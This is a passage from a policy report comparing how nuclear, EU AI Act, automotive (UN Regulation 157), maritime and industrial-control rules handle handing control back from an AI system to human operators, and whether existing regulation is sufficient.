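Canadian regulations require a nuclear licensee to have enough qualified workers present to do the licensed work safely. Reactor operators and shift supervisors at power stations also need certification from CNSC. Its regulatory documents, such as the one on reactor design, contain requirements and guidance, and the requirements become binding when CNSC makes them part of a plant's licensing basis. A Canadian licensee that replaced operators with an AI would still have to show that enough qualified people were present to run the plant when the AI failed.

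Many regulators base their rules on the IAEA's safety standards, which do not bind countries by themselves. In October 2023, ONR chaired a week-long IAEA meeting on AI in nuclear safety, with 67 participants from 25 countries. The meeting led to a technical document on the safety implications of AI in nuclear power plants. In April 2024, ONR had a leading role in drafting it and expected it to be published late that year. Such documents let countries share experience, but they rank below the safety standards and cannot require a plant to provide a handover.

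### The EU's rule on stopping an AI

The European Union's AI Act is binding law written specifically for AI. Article 14, on human oversight, applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, notice abnormal behaviour, and disregard or reverse their output. People must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". Suppliers must also take account of automation bias.

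Article 26 requires the organisation using the AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and normally to keep the system's logs for at least six months.

The high-risk list includes AI that serves as a safety component in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water, which could cover some AI in a nuclear power station. Chemical works are not on the list, though their AI may still be high-risk if it is a safety component of machinery or another product that needs an independent safety assessment under EU law. Coverage therefore doesn't closely follow the hazard, and an AI at a small waterworks might be high-risk under the Act while one that controls cooling in a dangerous chemical process might not be.

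Article 14 sets no time for a takeover. Its safe state also covers only how the AI system halts, which is narrower than what a plant needs. If cooling has to continue after the AI stops, the AI supplier may know nothing about the equipment that takes over, so the dutyholder has to provide that equipment and test it together with the AI system.

Under the original text of the EU AI Act, these duties would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as electricity supply, and no later than August 2028 for AI in regulated products. British plants are outside the Act, but a British company that sells a high-risk AI system in the EU has to comply.

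### Cars, ships and control networks

The most exact handover rule is UN Regulation 157. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed, so that the driver does not have to steer or watch the road continuously. It first allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. It binds manufacturers in countries that apply it under a 1958 UN agreement, which the United States has not joined.

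When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand, which must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre, slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before beginning the manoeuvre, unless the system or the car has a severe failure. Once stopped, the car may not move off again unless the driver acts, and the system stays unavailable until the next time someone starts the car.

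Even when everything is working, the car must also check that the driver is available, using signs such as blinking, head movements and use of the controls. If it cannot confirm this, it warns the driver and then issues a transition demand. Few control rooms have a comparable check, although a lone operator could also fall asleep.

For an event known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the system must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before that point even if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the regulation's normal upper limit for this manoeuvre, takes about another 160 metres. The demand therefore has to come at least 520 metres before the end of the motorway.

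A plant could use the same method to set the limits of its operational envelope. Designers would work backwards from the dangerous condition, allowing time first for the automatic shutdown and then for the operator to respond. They should not copy the ten seconds, because a plant operator usually needs much longer than a driver to understand what is wrong.

Regulation 157 can be so exact because it covers one task in one kind of vehicle. In January 2026, a UN working group agreed a draft regulation for automated driving in general, including vehicles with no driver. The draft relies more on a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and monitoring of vehicles in use. Car regulation has therefore moved closer to the nuclear approach for this wider range of vehicles.

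For ships, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) scheduled a voluntary code on autonomous vessels for adoption in May 2026, with a mandatory version to take effect in 2032. Its members agreed that every such ship should have a human master, who may be ashore but must have the means to intervene. The draft code also includes a fallback state, which the ship enters when it can no longer stay within its operating limits. The right fallback depends on where the ship is, because drifting may not be safe near rocks.

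Cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and other allied countries published non-binding joint guidance in December 2025 on AI in industrial control systems. They advise operators to keep people involved in important decisions and to provide fail-safe mechanisms, so that an AI can fail without disrupting critical operations. They also advise against letting large language models make safety decisions. The guidance covers a danger that most handover rules omit, which is that an attacker who can alter the AI's data may also be able to alter the operator's display. The person taking over therefore needs at least one instrument that the attacker cannot reach through the same network.

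The main texts differ most in what they require on time:

| Text | Legal force | Handover | Time | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British nuclear site licence | Binding | Competent people do work that affects safety | No figure | Working safety mechanisms |
| ONR's draft principles | Guidance | People need information, procedures and training | About 30 minutes before safety depends on people | Stable and safe after any fault in the design basis |
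| US reactor regulations | Binding | A licensed operator is at the controls | No figure | Protection fails into a safe or otherwise acceptable state |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding once it applies | People can override or stop the AI | No figure | The AI halts in a safe state |
| UN Regulation 157 | Binding where countries apply it | The car demands that the driver take over | At least 10 seconds, except in a severe failure | The car slows to a stop |

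### Are the existing rules enough?

ONR and the NRC both think that their existing frameworks can handle AI. In May 2026, ONR concluded from its sandbox that companies could safely pursue a wider range of AI uses within the existing framework than they had first proposed. Goal-setting law has an advantage because the duty to reduce risk applies to whatever a dutyholder installs, while a rule written in 2020 for one kind of neural network might already be out of date.

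The sandbox supports the claim that the framework can accommodate safe AI. It is much weaker evidence that inspectors would recognise an unsafe handover in a full safety case, because nobody in the sandbox had to decide whether to permit a working plant. ONR leaves that decision to an independent regulatory team.

Research for the regulators is also more cautious than their public statements. In the 2021 study for ONR, Adelard found the safety principles strong but concluded that people would have to interpret the supporting guidance and develop new reasoning before applying the guidance meaningfully to machine learning. NCC Group's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) still proposed a programme of work for ONR to make its regulation of AI effective. The three regulators themselves wrote in 2024 that design standards for nuclear AI did not provide sufficient assurance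 where the consequences of failure are high.

Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf raise a different objection in *Fission for Algorithms*, a 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry. They argue that governments are weakening nuclear safeguards to build power stations quickly for AI data centres. They also criticise plans to speed up licensing by having generative AI produce the documents, because they think preparing and reviewing a safety case is part of what makes a plant safe.

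Their main concern is the pace and rigour of nuclear regulation rather than AI in the control room, but pace and rigour also affect handover. It is easy to claim that operators will respond in time, but checking the claim is slow because a reviewer has to question the assumptions and watch crews in a simulator. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to set an 18-month limit for final decisions on applications for new reactors. If reviewers run short of time, they may accept an optimistic claim about people more readily than a faulty calculation, because the claim contains no obvious error.

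Britain is also reforming its nuclear regulation. An independent taskforce made 47 recommendations in November 2025, and the UK government has accepted the principle of all of them. The government says the reforms will keep Britain aligned with international safety standards.

ONR's draft principles raise several of the radiation doses below which inspectors should not seek further improvements. For an accident, the level rises from 0.01 to 0.1 millisieverts for someone outside the site, and from 0.1 to 0.5 for someone on it. If an AI fault could expose someone outside the site to at most 0.05 millisieverts, inspectors would no longer treat it as significant when they check the dutyholder's list of possible faults.

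The tenfold increase is to 0.1 millisieverts, which is less than a twentieth of the dose an average person in Britain receives each year, mostly from natural sources. The dutyholder must still by law reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The change is therefore weak evidence that ONR is relaxing its control of serious accidents. ONR's reason for the change is that inspectors should concentrate on larger risks. This is sound if they spend the time saved on harder questions, such as whether a crew can take over from an AI.

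Guerra and Khlaaf's objection to automated paperwork is stronger. The draft's rule on disclosing the use of AI would help reviewers know where to look, but it would not give the dutyholder's engineers the understanding they lack. If an AI writes the part of a safety case about handover and the engineers only check that it reads well, they and the operators they train may not learn which display goes blank when the AI fails.

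The two sides are partly answering different questions. Existing law is sufficient for a regulator to refuse an AI whose failure nobody could handle. It is much less helpful to a dutyholder that wants to know what a good handover looks like, or to an inspector who has to compare two proposals. Regulators could close much of this gap through guidance, without new legislation. The guidance might adopt the structure of Regulation 157 without its ten-second figure. For each function, the dutyholder would state what triggers a handover request, when timing starts, how long the equipment waits for a response, what it does if none comes, and who may return control to the AI.
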